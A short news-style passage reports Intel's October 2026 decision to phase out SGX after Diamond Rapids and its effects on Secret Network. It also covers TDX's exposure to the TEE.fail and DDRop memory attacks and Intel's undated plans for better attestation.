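In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX, the technology on which Secret Network runs. It did not give security as a reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s. Intel wants customers to move to TDX, which needs fewer changes to their software.

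Moving from SGX to TDX does not restore the protections that server memory encryption lacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against TDX. It also puts more software inside the protected area, because a virtual machine contains an operating system where an SGX enclave contains one program. Secret Network must either rebuild its contracts' environment for TDX or stay on hardware that Intel will stop supporting.

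Intel will probably have to rebuild part of TDX as well, because the SGX enclave that the TEE.fail team attacked holds the key that certifies TDX quotes. Intel has promised improved attestation, post-quantum cryptography and better protection for data that moves between a virtual machine and devices such as GPUs, but has given no dates.
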